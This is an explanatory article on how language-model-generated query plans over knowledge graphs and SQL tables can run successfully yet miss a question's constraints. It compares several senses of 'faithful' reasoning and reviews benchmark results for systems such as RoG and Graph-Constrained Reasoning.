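# Executable reasoning plans and the constraints of the question

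## Plans, constraints and the meanings of "faithful"

Question answering over structured data means answering a question in ordinary language from a store of facts with a fixed format, usually a knowledge graph or a set of database tables. In many recent systems, a large language model first writes a plan, which is a series of steps that a computer can carry out on the store. Readers can trace the resulting answer back to recorded facts, which they can't do with an answer from the model's memory. However, a plan can run without error and still return the answer to a different question.

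### Graphs, tables and plans

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as (Paris, capital_of, France), in which a named relation joins an entity to another entity or to a value like a date. Most experiments on such plans use Freebase, a general-purpose graph. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) put its size at about 126 million triples in *Reasoning on Graphs*. A table holds the same sort of facts in rows and columns.

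SPARQL is a query language for graphs. A SPARQL query lists triples with variables in place of the unknowns, and the query engine finds every way to fill them in. SQL is the usual query language for tables. An SQL query names the columns to return and, in its WHERE clause, the conditions a row must meet.

A plan may be a complete query in one of these languages, a short program, or only a relation path, which is a sequence of relations to follow from an entity in the question. Luo and colleagues illustrate relation paths with the question "Who is the child of Alice" and the path marry_to → father_of. The system starts at Alice, follows every marry_to relation and reaches Bob, then follows every father_of relation from Bob and reaches Charlie. The path specifies the relations but not the entities they lead to, so it can have many endpoints. In Luo and colleagues' system, a language model then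 generates the answer from the retrieved paths. If the plan is a SPARQL query, the engine's result can be used directly as the answer.

The path in their example finds the children of Alice's husband, Bob. It includes any child Bob has from an earlier marriage and misses any child Alice has with someone else. If the graph contains no such children, nobody running the plan would notice the error.

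Authors also differ on when to call a plan executable. Some require only that it run without error. *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) applies a stricter test. Its knowledge graph question answering (KGQA) system runs each generated SPARQL query and discards any that returns an error or an empty set. The path from Alice to Charlie passes both tests.

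### Constraints

A constraint is a condition that the question places on its answer. The usual classification comes from *Constraint-Based Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Bao, Duan and colleagues, 2016), which drew on search-engine queries. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) reuses five of those types in a system where a language model checks reasoning paths against the question. The examples below come from the two papers.

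| Constraint | Condition on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | It must be a certain kind of thing | "What city did Esther live in?" |
| Multi-entity | It must stand in the right relation to two or more named entities | "Which team owned by Malcolm Glazer has Tim Howard playing for it?" |
| Explicit time | It must fit a stated date or period | "who is the governor of Kentucky 2012?" |
| Implicit time | It must fit a period that the question gives only through another event | "Who was the Secretary of State when Andrew Jackson was the president?" |
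| Ordinal | It must hold a certain place in a ranking | "what is the second longest river in China?" |

Bao and colleagues' sixth type, aggregation, covers questions that ask for a count. A question can have several constraints. In their sample of web queries, the type constraint was the most common, at 38.8 per cent, followed by multi-entity at 30.6 per cent and explicit time at 10.4 per cent. Ordinal constraints came to 5.1 per cent and implicit time constraints to 3.5 per cent.

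Constraints must apply to the right part of a plan and in the right order. Bao and colleagues work through the question "Who was the first president of United States after 2000?" The basic path runs from the United States, through records of terms in office, to the people who held them. The question adds three constraints: the office must be the presidency, the term must begin after 2000, and the term must be the first of those that remain. All three apply to the record in the middle of the path, not to the person at its end. A plan that picks the first president before applying the date selects George Washington, then rules him out and returns no answer. A bare relation path cannot express a date, a rank or a second entity, so a system that plans in relation paths must handle these conditions elsewhere or omit them.

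The effect of leaving out constraints depends on the test questions. Most work on knowledge graphs uses three benchmarks built on Freebase. The counts of constrained test questions come from *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), which presents CCoR, a system that runs constraints as queries.

- WebQSP (2016) consists of questions that people typed into a search engine; 402 of 1,639 carry a constraint.
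- ComplexWebQuestions, or CWQ (2018), builds harder questions out of those in WebQSP; 2,266 of 3,520 carry one.
- GrailQA (2020) tests whether a system can handle combinations of relations, and whole relations, that its training data lacked; 974 of the 1,000 questions that Liu and colleagues used carry one.

About three quarters of WebQSP questions therefore have no constraints, so a method that ignores constraints can still score well on that dataset. In GrailQA, by contrast, a single relation leads to the answer for 769 of its 1,000 questions, but nearly all of them have a constraint, so path length is a poor guide to how much a plan can leave out.

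Each benchmark supplies a reference query as the correct reading of each question. A common score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions on which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query. Work on graphs more often compares the final answer with a stored list, and the stored answers are often wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples by hand and judged the stored answer correct for 52 per cent of 100 WebQSP questions, 49.33 per cent of 300 from CWQ and 30 per cent of 60 from GrailQA. Some of the errors are just outdated facts, since the last official release of Freebase dates from 2016. WebQSP, for example, still lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru. Other errors violate a constraint in the question. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" the stored answer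 is 2005, a year instead of a place, so a plan that matched the question would be marked wrong.

### An invented example

The following case is made up, and small enough to check by eye. The question is "Which Portuguese directors made a film released after 2010 that won the Dove Prize?" As a graph, the source holds these triples:

```
(Dove Prize, awarded_to, Film A)
(Dove Prize, awarded_to, Film B)
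(Dove Prize, awarded_to, Film C)

(Film A, released, 2008)   (Film A, directed_by, Costa)
(Film B, released, 2014)   (Film B, directed_by, Lima)
(Film C, released, 2016)   (Film C, directed_by, Weber)
(Film D, released, 2012)   (Film D, directed_by, Sousa)

(Costa, nationality, Portugal)   (Lima, nationality, Portugal)
(Weber, nationality, Germany)    (Sousa, nationality, Portugal)
```

The same facts fit in one table, called films:

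| film | year | director | nationality | prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2008 | Costa | Portuguese | Dove Prize |
| B | 2014 | Lima | Portuguese | Dove Prize |
| C | 2016 | Weber | German | Dove Prize |
| D | 2012 | Sousa | Portuguese | none |

The correct query in SPARQL, with the prefixes left out, is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director WHERE {
  :Dove_Prize :awarded_to  ?film .
  ?film       :released    ?year .
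  ?film       :directed_by ?director .
  ?director   :nationality :Portugal .
  FILTER (?year > 2010)
}
```

And in SQL:

```
SELECT DISTINCT director FROM films
WHERE prize = 'Dove Prize' AND year > 2010
  AND nationality = 'Portuguese';
```

Both return Lima. Each of the three conditions affects the result on these data. Without the date, the result is Costa and Lima; without the nationality, it is Lima and Weber; and without the prize, it is Lima and Sousa.

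A plan can also include every condition but put one in the wrong place. Suppose it collects the Portuguese directors who have won the Dove Prize, separately collects the directors with any film after 2010, and returns the names on both lists. The result is again Lima. But to match the question, the same film must have won the prize and come out after 2010. If Costa releases a film in 2020 that wins nothing, the plan will return Costa as well. Such a plan is spurious because it gives the right answer on the data at hand without matching the question.

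Some systems accept plans of this sort on purpose. *Chain-of-Query* (2025) has language models build an SQL query clause by clause, and its instructions for the WHERE clause include a rule against filtering for a "top 10" if the table has exactly ten rows. This is sensible for a fixed table, but the query becomes wrong if someone adds an eleventh row.

### Four things that authors call "faithful"

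Papers on these systems nearly all promise faithful reasoning, and they do not mean the same thing by it. At least four properties go by the name:

- every step of the plan is a fact in the source;
- the answer follows from running the plan;
- the plan matches the question;
- the plan reports how the model reached its answer.

Luo and colleagues use "faithful" to mean faithful to the source. They describe relation paths "grounded by KGs" as "faithful plans", and their training method defines the phrase exactly. Given a question with a known answer, they count a relation path as valid if at least one instance of it in the graph joins an entity in the question to the answer. They treat all valid paths as equally good, but in practice they train on the shortest. In the film example, the path awarded_to → directed_by qualifies because it joins the Dove Prize to Lima, but it also leads to Costa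 and Weber. If the graph stores nationality in both directions, the single step from Portugal to its nationals also qualifies, and it returns Costa, Lima and Sousa. Every step of both paths is in the graph, but neither path matches the question.

Some systems lack even this property. Many just place retrieved triples in the model's input and let it generate an answer. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that such an answer can truthfully be described as generated with graph context, but not as verified step by step in the graph.

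In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) aim to make the answer follow from running the plan. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, but the answer need not follow from the reasoning. Lyu and colleagues instead have the language model translate the question into a chain of comments and code, in Python or a logic language for instance, which a deterministic solver executes to get the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, OpenAI's Codex model reached 72.3 per cent accuracy this way, against 63.3 with ordinary chain-of-thought. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points when the model had to work out the final answer itself instead of calling the solver.

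The guarantee applies only once the code exists. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque" and that faithfulness in their sense does not make an answer correct. They also had crowd workers examine chains that had led to a right answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the workers found only 66.7 per cent of these chains fully correct, and when Lyu and colleagues checked the complaints, they thought few were mistaken. With only two possible answers, a flawed chain often reaches the right one. For example, one chain correctly concluded that Karachi was among Alexander the Great's conquests, but relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

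*Logic-LM* (2023), a system from the same year with the same division of labour, defines faithfulness differently. Faithfulness there holds only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", so the guarantee depends on a correct translation. This is a demanding condition. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists among the weaknesses of solver-based methods that small translation errors can badly distort the result and that information can get lost when the question is turned into symbols. A date missing from the query is one such loss. The path awarded_to → directed_by leads with certainty to Costa, Lima and Weber, using only facts in the graph. Two of the four properties therefore hold, but the answer is still wrong because the plan left out the date and the nationality.

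To match the question, a plan must look for what the question asks for, with all its constraints and no others. Liu and colleagues come close to this definition by requiring faithful reasoning to ground both the search for candidates and the handling of constraints in the graph. For tables, *ROSE* (2026), a metric for generated SQL, has a working version of the definition. It uses a language model as a judge, with instructions to fail a query that omits an explicit filter or adds one on an attribute unrelated to the question. Differences of form, such as joining tables by another route, do not count against the query. By this standard, "year >= 2011" is as good as "year > 2010" in the film query, but the query fails if it adds a condition on the director's age, even if Lima meets that condition.

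The remaining property concerns the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they separate it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the content-word highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs.

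A query can match the question without having this property, and the reverse is also possible. A model might recall from its training text that Lima won the prize and write the correct query because it leads to that name. The query would then match the question but misrepresent the model's reasoning. If a model overlooked the date and wrote a query without it, the query would accurately reflect the model's misreading of the question.

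The two properties also need different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human-supplied correct labels, because both measure what people expect the model to do. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful step much as they do, as one that accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning, but its instructions for labelling steps supply the correct answer along with the model's text. A reference query is also a human-supplied label. Comparing a plan with it is a natural way to check whether the plan matches the question, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the comparison is not evidence of how the model arrived at the plan.

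## What successful execution can prove

If a plan runs and returns a result, the source contains something that satisfies the plan. The film queries that left out the date, the nationality or the prize all ran and returned results. More generally, for a large class of queries, leaving out a condition cannot make a working query fail.

### Why a missing condition does not show

A conjunctive query consists only of conditions joined by "and". Its result contains every value of the output variable for which some choice of the other variables makes all the conditions true. Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, give the example "List all departments that sell pens and pencils" and remark that many queries people ask in practice have this form. Their definition has no comparisons such as "year > 2010", but the following argument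 works with comparisons too.

Let Q be a query with conditions C₁ to Cₙ, and let Q⁻ be the same query without Cₙ. Suppose that Lima is in the result of Q on a database D. Then some film and some year, together with Lima, satisfy all n conditions. The same film and year satisfy the first n − 1 conditions, so Lima is also in the result of Q⁻. This holds for every answer, and therefore:

Q(D) ⊆ Q⁻(D)

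If Q(D) is not empty, Q⁻(D) cannot be empty either. Repeating the step covers any number of missing conditions, as long as those that remain still mention the output variable. On the films, with the link from film to director always kept, the results are:

| Conditions kept | Result |
|---|---|
| Prize, date, nationality | Lima |
| Prize, nationality | Costa, Lima |
| Prize, date | Lima, Weber |
| Date, nationality | Lima, Sousa |
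| Prize | Costa, Lima, Weber |
| None of the three | Costa, Lima, Weber, Sousa |

Lima appears in every row, so someone who knows that Lima is a correct answer might find any of these results convincing. Requiring a non-empty result makes the problem slightly worse, because it favours plans with fewer conditions. If Film B were missing from the data, the correct query would return nothing, while the query without a date would still return Costa.

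*Graph Query Generation with Constraint-guided Large Language Agents* (Wang, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with every condition it has found. If the query misses expected answers, the system drops conditions one at a time to recover them. It then tightens the query again, because the relaxed version may return too many results. In the paper's example, a query for drugs that treat tetany, a muscle spasm disorder, finds the right disease but does not restrict the results to approved drugs.

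### Superlatives, counts and negation

The argument holds only if each condition acts as a separate filter. Wang and colleagues list the constructions that don't work this way, including negation, "exactly k", aggregates such as counts, and ranking with a cut-off. They set these aside and check them after the main search.

When a question asks for a superlative, dropping a condition can replace the correct answer instead of adding wrong ones to it. The latest Dove Prize film by a Portuguese director is Film B, by Lima. Without the nationality condition, the latest is Film C, by Weber, so the query returns Weber instead of Lima. Both queries run successfully and return one name, so the error isn't visible from the execution.

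Running a query that omits a constraint may or may not expose the error, depending on whether the count is the answer or a condition in the question. "How many Portuguese directors have won the Dove Prize?" has the answer 2, and the query without the nationality returns 3. A count returns a number even if nothing qualifies, so a non-empty result is no evidence that the query is correct. In "Which prize has gone to exactly two Portuguese directors?", the count is a condition. The correct query returns the Dove Prize, but the query without the nationality finds three directors and returns nothing, which exposes the omission.

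Negation can also expose a dropped constraint. The correct answer to "Which films do not have a Portuguese director?" is Film C. If the plan loses the word "Portuguese", it looks for films with no director and finds none. However, a plan that drops the whole negated condition returns all four films.

Database theorists usually use "monotonic" for a related property, which concerns adding facts instead of dropping conditions. In the chapter *Conjunctive Queries* of their 1995 textbook *Foundations of Databases*, Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu prove that adding facts never removes an answer to a conjunctive query. They give "Which theaters in New York show only Woody Allen films?" as an example of a non-conjunctive query that lacks this property, since adding a showing of another director's film can remove a theater from the list.

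### How much a run should raise confidence

A run can still be evidence, even if it proves nothing about the match. Let M mean that the plan matches the question and R that it runs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a match after a successful run:

P(M | R) = P(R | M) P(M) / [P(R | M) P(M) + P(R | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose that 60 per cent of a system's plans are right, that all of these run, and that 90 per cent of the wrong ones run too. Out of 100 plans, 60 right ones and 36 wrong ones run. The probability that a plan that runs is right is then 60/96, or 62.5 per cent, barely more than the 60 per cent for all plans. If only half of the wrong plans run, the probability rises to 60/80, or 75 per cent.

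A successful run multiplies the odds of a match by the ratio P(R | M) / P(R | not M), which is 1.11 and 2 in the two cases above. If a decoding method forces every path to exist in the graph, right and wrong paths exist equally often, so the ratio is 1 and a path's existence is no evidence of a match. The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose a run counts as successful only if it returns something, and 80 per cent of right plans and 90 per cent of wrong ones do so. A success then lowers confidence in a match from 60 to about 57 per cent.

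Some recent studies report enough counts to calculate these quantities. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote SQL for 500 questions about a business database, with the real table and column names in its prompt. In *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), models had to rewrite 180 SQL statements to run faster without changing their results. "Right" in the table means that the result matched the expected one on the test database, which is a weaker condition than matching the question.

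| Model and task | Right, out of all | Wrong ones that ran | Right, out of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, questions (*SAL*) | 313 of 500 (62.6%) | 174 of 187 (93%) | 313 of 487 (64.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V4, rewriting (*SQL-RewriteBench*) | 127 of 180 (70.6%) | 44 of 53 (83%) | 127 of 171 (74.3%) |
| Kimi-K2.5, rewriting (*SQL-RewriteBench*) | 97 of 180 (53.9%) | 11 of 83 (13%) | 97 of 108 (89.8%) |
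| GPT-5.5, rewriting (*SQL-RewriteBench*) | 171 of 180 (95.0%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 171 of 178 (96.1%) |

The first row is close to the invented case, with a successful run adding less than two percentage points. Kimi-K2.5 is the exception because 48 of its 72 outputs that failed to run contained ellipses or placeholder text where SQL should have been. Execution is a good test for unfinished queries but a poor one for finished queries that answer a different question. Checking the size of the result may not help either, since 37 of DeepSeek-V4's 44 wrong results had the right number of rows.

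How much a successful run proves also depends on what the system did beforehand. When GPT-4o-mini did not have the column names, 97.6 per cent of its queries failed because they used names that did not exist. When it had the names and a check repaired bad ones, only 13 of the 500 queries failed to run. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were in queries that ran but returned the wrong result. During the evaluation, SAL compared each result with the reference result and, if they differed, asked the model to try again. These retries corrected none of the 174 wrong queries.

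Error messages help even less with such mistakes, because a query that runs produces none. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could revise its SQL after an error. The revisions dealt with undefined columns and similar faults, but not queries that ran but didn't match the request, for example because the model had confused two columns with similar names.

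*Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026) reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote SPARQL queries for 513 questions, with only a formal description of the graph's structure as context. About 99.4 per cent of the queries ran, but none returned the expected result. Because every query was wrong, running successfully did not make a query any more likely to be correct.

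An empty result is stronger evidence about whether a query is correct than a non-empty one, but only if the question is known to have an answer in the graph. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) counts every empty answer as an error because every question in its benchmarks meets this condition. A user's question may not, so an empty result could be correct.

### The same result and the same meaning

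The table above counts a query as right if its result matches the expected one on a single database. Under Chandra and Merlin's definition, two queries are equivalent only if their results agree on every database to which both apply. If Film A were deleted, the query without a date would return only Lima, as the correct query does, and the two would score the same even though neither query had changed.

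*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A query that lacks the condition "Salary > 50000" still passes if every employee it selects from the test data earns more than that. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) includes such cases in what it calls silent divergence, where a query agrees with the reference on the main database but breaks a stated constraint on a second database built so that the constraint affects the result.

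Running queries can settle whether two conjunctive queries, Q and Q′, are equivalent. The test replaces each variable in Q with its own made-up constant, treats the conditions of Q as a small database, and runs Q′ on it. Q′ returns the constant that stands for Q's output if and only if every answer to Q is also an answer to Q′ on every database. The two queries are equivalent exactly when the test succeeds in both directions.

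Take the film query without its date, since the basic test does not allow comparisons. Let Q ask for Portuguese directors of Dove Prize films, and let Q′ leave out the nationality. Q turns into three facts:

```
(Dove Prize, awarded_to, f)
(f, directed_by, d)
(d, nationality, Portugal)
```

Q′ returns d on these facts, so every answer to Q is an answer to Q′. The database built from Q′ contains only the first two facts. Q returns nothing on it because it contains no nationality, so the two queries differ on this database and are not equivalent. A successful run can thus prove a great deal about two queries if someone chooses the database for that purpose, rather than using whatever data the source happens to contain.

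Testing whether two conjunctive queries are equivalent is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. According to *Quantum Computing for Query Containment of Conjunctive Queries* (2026), the one-way test is just as hard even if every relation joins only two things, as in a knowledge graph. This may matter little in practice. The running time grows with the length of the query, not with the amount of data, as Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu point out in *Static Analysis and Optimization*, another chapter of their textbook, and most queries are short.

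Ordinary features of query languages make the problem harder:

- **Comparisons and missing values.** To compare "year > 2010" with "year > 2012", a tester must put an actual year in the tiny database. With 2014 both queries return the director, and with 2011 only one does, so a single database is not enough. Sternbach and Cohen (2026), in *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?*, explain that known tests need exponentially many databases for comparisons, and also for the missing values that SQL calls nulls. They found smaller sets that suffice. In one example with nulls, two databases do the work of 64.
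- **Duplicates.** SQL lists Lima twice if two of Lima's films qualify, unless the query includes DISTINCT. Once duplicates count, nobody knows whether any procedure can always decide if one conjunctive query's result lies within another's. *Attacking Diophantus* (2026) describes the problem as open for more than thirty years. For queries that also allow "or" or "not equal", Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, report that no such procedure exists.
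- **Negation.** Queries that can freely combine "and", "or", "not" and "for all" have an undecidable equivalence problem even without duplicates. No program can give the correct verdict on every pair.

A program can test two queries on one database after another. If the queries differ on any database, the program will eventually find one where they do, but if they never differ, the search may go on for ever. So a single disagreement proves that two queries are not equivalent, but in general no number of agreements proves that they are. Many pairs are still easy to settle, and practical equivalence checkers depend on this.

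### Comparing a query with an English question

These results all concern two queries, each of which has a definite output on every database, so it makes sense to ask whether the outputs always agree. An English question has no definite output until somebody defines one, usually by writing a reference query. A checker can then compare the model's query with the reference query, but it can't check whether the reference query matches the question.

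The question about Portuguese directors leaves several things open. "Portuguese" could refer to citizenship or place of birth. A film might premiere at a festival in 2010 and reach cinemas in 2011. A co-director may or may not count as having "made" the film. Each choice gives a different query, and on some database the results will differ. Zeng and colleagues accept that one question may have several correct but non-equivalent queries, and that judging them is partly subjective.

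Conditions that the speaker never states are harder still. The question "Which drugs are used to treat tetany?" doesn't mention approval, but Wang and colleagues treat approval as part of what the user wants, so they consider a query without it incomplete. On a literal reading, the same condition is an unwanted addition. No theorem about queries can settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what the person meant. Their system guarantees soundness and completeness only relative to reference answers that a user or a language model provides.

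### Six kinds of mismatch

The table groups mismatches by the error in the plan. The correct answer is Lima in every row. Every row uses the original question except the row on ranking, which uses "Who directed the first Dove Prize film released after 2010?"

| Mismatch | Faulty plan | Result | Can execution catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | Leaves out the date | Costa, Lima | No, if the query only joins conditions with "and" |
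| Near-miss relation | Uses a relation for nominations, which in this version of the graph joins the prize to all four films | Lima, Sousa | Only if the wrong relation leads nowhere |
| Constraint on the wrong entity | (a) Looks for the director's release year | Nothing | Yes |
| | (b) Accepts any film by the director after 2010 | Lima | No |
| Reversed relation | Follows directed_by from director to film | Nothing | Yes, if the two ends are different kinds of thing |
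| Wrong order of filtering and ranking | Picks the first Dove Prize film, then applies the date | Nothing | Yes in this case, but not always |
| Added constraint | Also requires a release after 2015 | Nothing | Only if no answer survives |

"Catch" here means that the run ends in an error or an empty result. In a relational database, an SQL query that names a missing column stops with an error. In a graph, a SPARQL query that names an unknown relation usually returns nothing. If the plans were in SPARQL, a check for errors alone would miss every empty result in the table.

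Reversal is easy to catch with directed_by because no director in the graph is directed by a film. It is harder to catch when a relation connects things of the same kind. Suppose Film B is a remake of Film A, and Film C is a remake of Film B. The answer to "Which film is a remake of Film B?" is Film C. A plan that follows the relation the wrong way returns Film A, which looks just as plausible.

If a question requires filtering before ranking, a plan that picks the single top item and then filters can return only the right item or nothing, barring ties. This is because an item that ranks first overall and passes the filter must also rank first among those that pass. A plan that picks several items before filtering can return an incomplete list. The first two Dove Prize films released after 2010 are B and C, but a plan that ranks first picks A and B, drops A and returns only B. Filtering first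 when the question requires ranking first can also go unnoticed. If the question is whether a Portuguese director made the latest Dove Prize film, and who, the answer is that none did, but a plan that filters by nationality first returns Lima.

Unlike an omitted constraint, an added one can only shrink the result of a conjunctive query. If the question had asked for directors of any nationality, the answer would be Lima and Weber, but adding the condition "after 2015" would leave only Weber. The run would look normal even though Lima was missing.

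*SAGA* (2026) divides real errors differently, sorting 111 wrong answers from SPINACH, an earlier system that writes SPARQL, into three groups. In 41 cases, the query applied a relation to the wrong type of entity, such as a relation meant for biological taxa to a human being. Some of these mistakes resemble the search for a director's release year, and an empty result may expose them. In 37 cases, the system looked up the wrong entity, which can happen alongside any of the six kinds of error above. A plan that starts from a different prize with a similar name will usually run and list that prize's directors. The other 33 queries had the right entities and relations but the wrong structure, such as a faulty aggregation.

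Comparing a plan's result with a reference result is a stricter test than only executing the plan, and it would reject every faulty plan in the table but one. The exception accepts any film by the director after 2010. It returns the correct result on the data used here and a wrong one only on other data, as in the earlier case where Costa releases a film in 2020.

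## Tests of stated reasoning paths against knowledge graphs

A program can check a reasoning path against a knowledge graph by looking up each step, without a reference query or a human judge. This catches facts that a language model has made up. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where is JaMarcus Russell from?" With no restriction on what it could write, a model gave his birthplace as Tampa and then answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer is correct, so a score based only on answers would count it as a success. The lookup rejects the path because the graph lists his birthplace as Mobile.

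Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* that scores for final answers don't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or used a simple heuristic. Free-form reasoning is hard to check automatically, but a sequence of triples is easy to check. People can also audit a path, since it names the facts that the answer is supposed to rest on. Luo and colleagues, who built Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), have high-stakes uses such as legal judgment and medical diagnosis in mind.

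All three papers call a path faithful if the graph contains it, though Nguyen and colleagues also require the path to end at a correct answer. This is one of the four senses of "faithful" described earlier, and it doesn't require the path to match the question.

### Relation paths as plans

RoG first uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model (2023, 7 billion parameters) to write three relation paths for the question. It then searches from the entities in the question and collects every chain of facts that follows one of these paths. Finally, the same model uses these chains to write the answer. Luo and colleagues prefer relation paths to full queries because generated queries often fail to run. They also expect the paths to stay valid as the graph changes, since new entities appear more often than new relations.

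RoG's top answer was correct for 85.7 per cent of WebQSP questions and 62.6 per cent of CWQ questions. To measure the last stage's contribution, Luo and colleagues removed it and returned the endpoint of every chain. Precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, fell from 74.8 to 46.9 per cent on WebQSP and from 57.7 to 18.9 per cent on CWQ, even though every endpoint lay on a chain of facts from the graph.

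Replacing RoG's planned chains with random chains from the graph halved its F1 score on WebQSP, from 70.8 to 35.2. F1 combines precision with the share of correct answers found. The model did better with no chains, scoring 49.7. On CWQ, it scored 56.2 with planned chains, 37.6 with random chains and 33.8 with none. The choice of plan therefore has a large effect on RoG's answers, and a chain's presence in the graph does not make it a useful substitute for a planned one.

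One of the paper's case studies uses a question about the home stadium of the baseball team that won the World Series in 1946. RoG's plan goes from the World Series to the winning team and then to its stadium. It leads to the St. Louis Cardinals and then to two places, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium, but the plan doesn't explain the choice because the same relations lead to both. The model may have learned from its training text that Roger Dean Stadium is the team's spring training ground. Without the graph, ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park. The Cardinals did play there in 1946, but the paper presents the answer as a hallucination.

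### Turning a chain of thought into a path

Nguyen and colleagues test ordinary chains of thought. They show a model five worked examples so that it writes its reasoning in short, regular steps. For each step, a program searches Freebase for the triple closest in meaning and checks whether the triple's two entities appear in the step. It combines these results into a score, and a step scoring below 0.7 counts as a factual error. The program counts a chain as a valid path if it has no factual errors, each step begins where the previous one ended, and the last step reaches a correct answer.

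The tests covered six models available in 2023 and used questions that need at least two steps, 1,421 from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the answers and for the paths.

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ paths | GrailQA answers | GrailQA paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
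| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. They also report that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, perhaps because larger models can recall more answers directly. The GrailQA figures broadly fit this pattern, but on CWQ Vicuna has by far the largest gap, at 28.6 points, and ChatGPT's gap is smaller than Qwen 7B's.

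Part of the gap comes from the checking method. Two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's chains on CWQ. About 95 per cent of the chains that the program accepted were valid, but it accepted only 84 per cent of the valid ones. The method also assumes that each step corresponds to one triple, that each question has one correct answer and that the graph is complete, so a true step counts as an error if Freebase lacks the fact. These assumptions may partly explain the very low path scores on GrailQA.

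In a separate test, the models were given a question, its answer and a path, and had to judge whether the path was valid. The invalid paths contained a wrong entity, had their steps in shuffled order or came from another question. Without worked examples, accuracy on CWQ ranged from 75 per cent for Qwen 7B to 93 per cent for Vicuna. The paths from other questions come closest to testing whether a path matches the question, but they usually start at the wrong entity and end at the wrong answer, so they are easy to reject. The test contained no paths with the right start and end but a missing date.

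Nguyen and colleagues also measure how far each generated path is from a reference path, which they extract from the benchmark's reference query. The extraction keeps only a route from an entity in the question to the answer, so a generated path can match the reference path completely and still leave out a constraint such as a date or a ranking.

### Limiting the model to existing paths

Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR) prevents the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph. It works as follows:

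1. A search collects every path of up to two steps from the entities in the question. The system writes each path out as text and stores it in a prefix tree, in which texts with the same beginning share a branch.
2. A fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, writes a path one token, or piece of text, at a time. The decoder allows only tokens that continue a branch of the tree. When the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a proposed answer. The system keeps the ten most probable paths with their answers.
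3. A general model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, reads the ten paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer.

In the second step, the score of a path with tokens w₁ to wₙ, for a question q, is:

∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) · C(w₁ … wᵢ)

P is the model's ordinary probability for the next token. C is 1 if the tokens so far begin a stored path and 0 otherwise, so one invalid token reduces the score of the whole path to zero.

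Applied to the film question from earlier, the tree would include these paths:

```
Dove Prize → awarded_to → Film A → directed_by → Costa
Dove Prize → awarded_to → Film B → directed_by → Lima
Dove Prize → awarded_to → Film C → directed_by → Weber
Dove Prize → awarded_to → Film B → released → 2014
```

After "Dove Prize → awarded_to → Film", the model can continue with A, B or C but not D, so it can't generate a path in which Sousa's film won the prize. It can still generate the path to Costa, whose film is too old, or the one to Weber, who is German. No single path here contains both the director and the year. The second model could combine two of the ten paths to apply the date, but the decoding doesn't require this.

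With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, GCR found at least one correct answer for 92.2 per cent of WebQSP questions and 75.8 per cent of CWQ questions. Luo and colleagues also report a "faithful reasoning ratio", the share of correctly answered questions whose reasoning path exists in the graph. The ratio was 100 per cent on both datasets, but fell to 48.1 per cent on CWQ when they removed the constraint.

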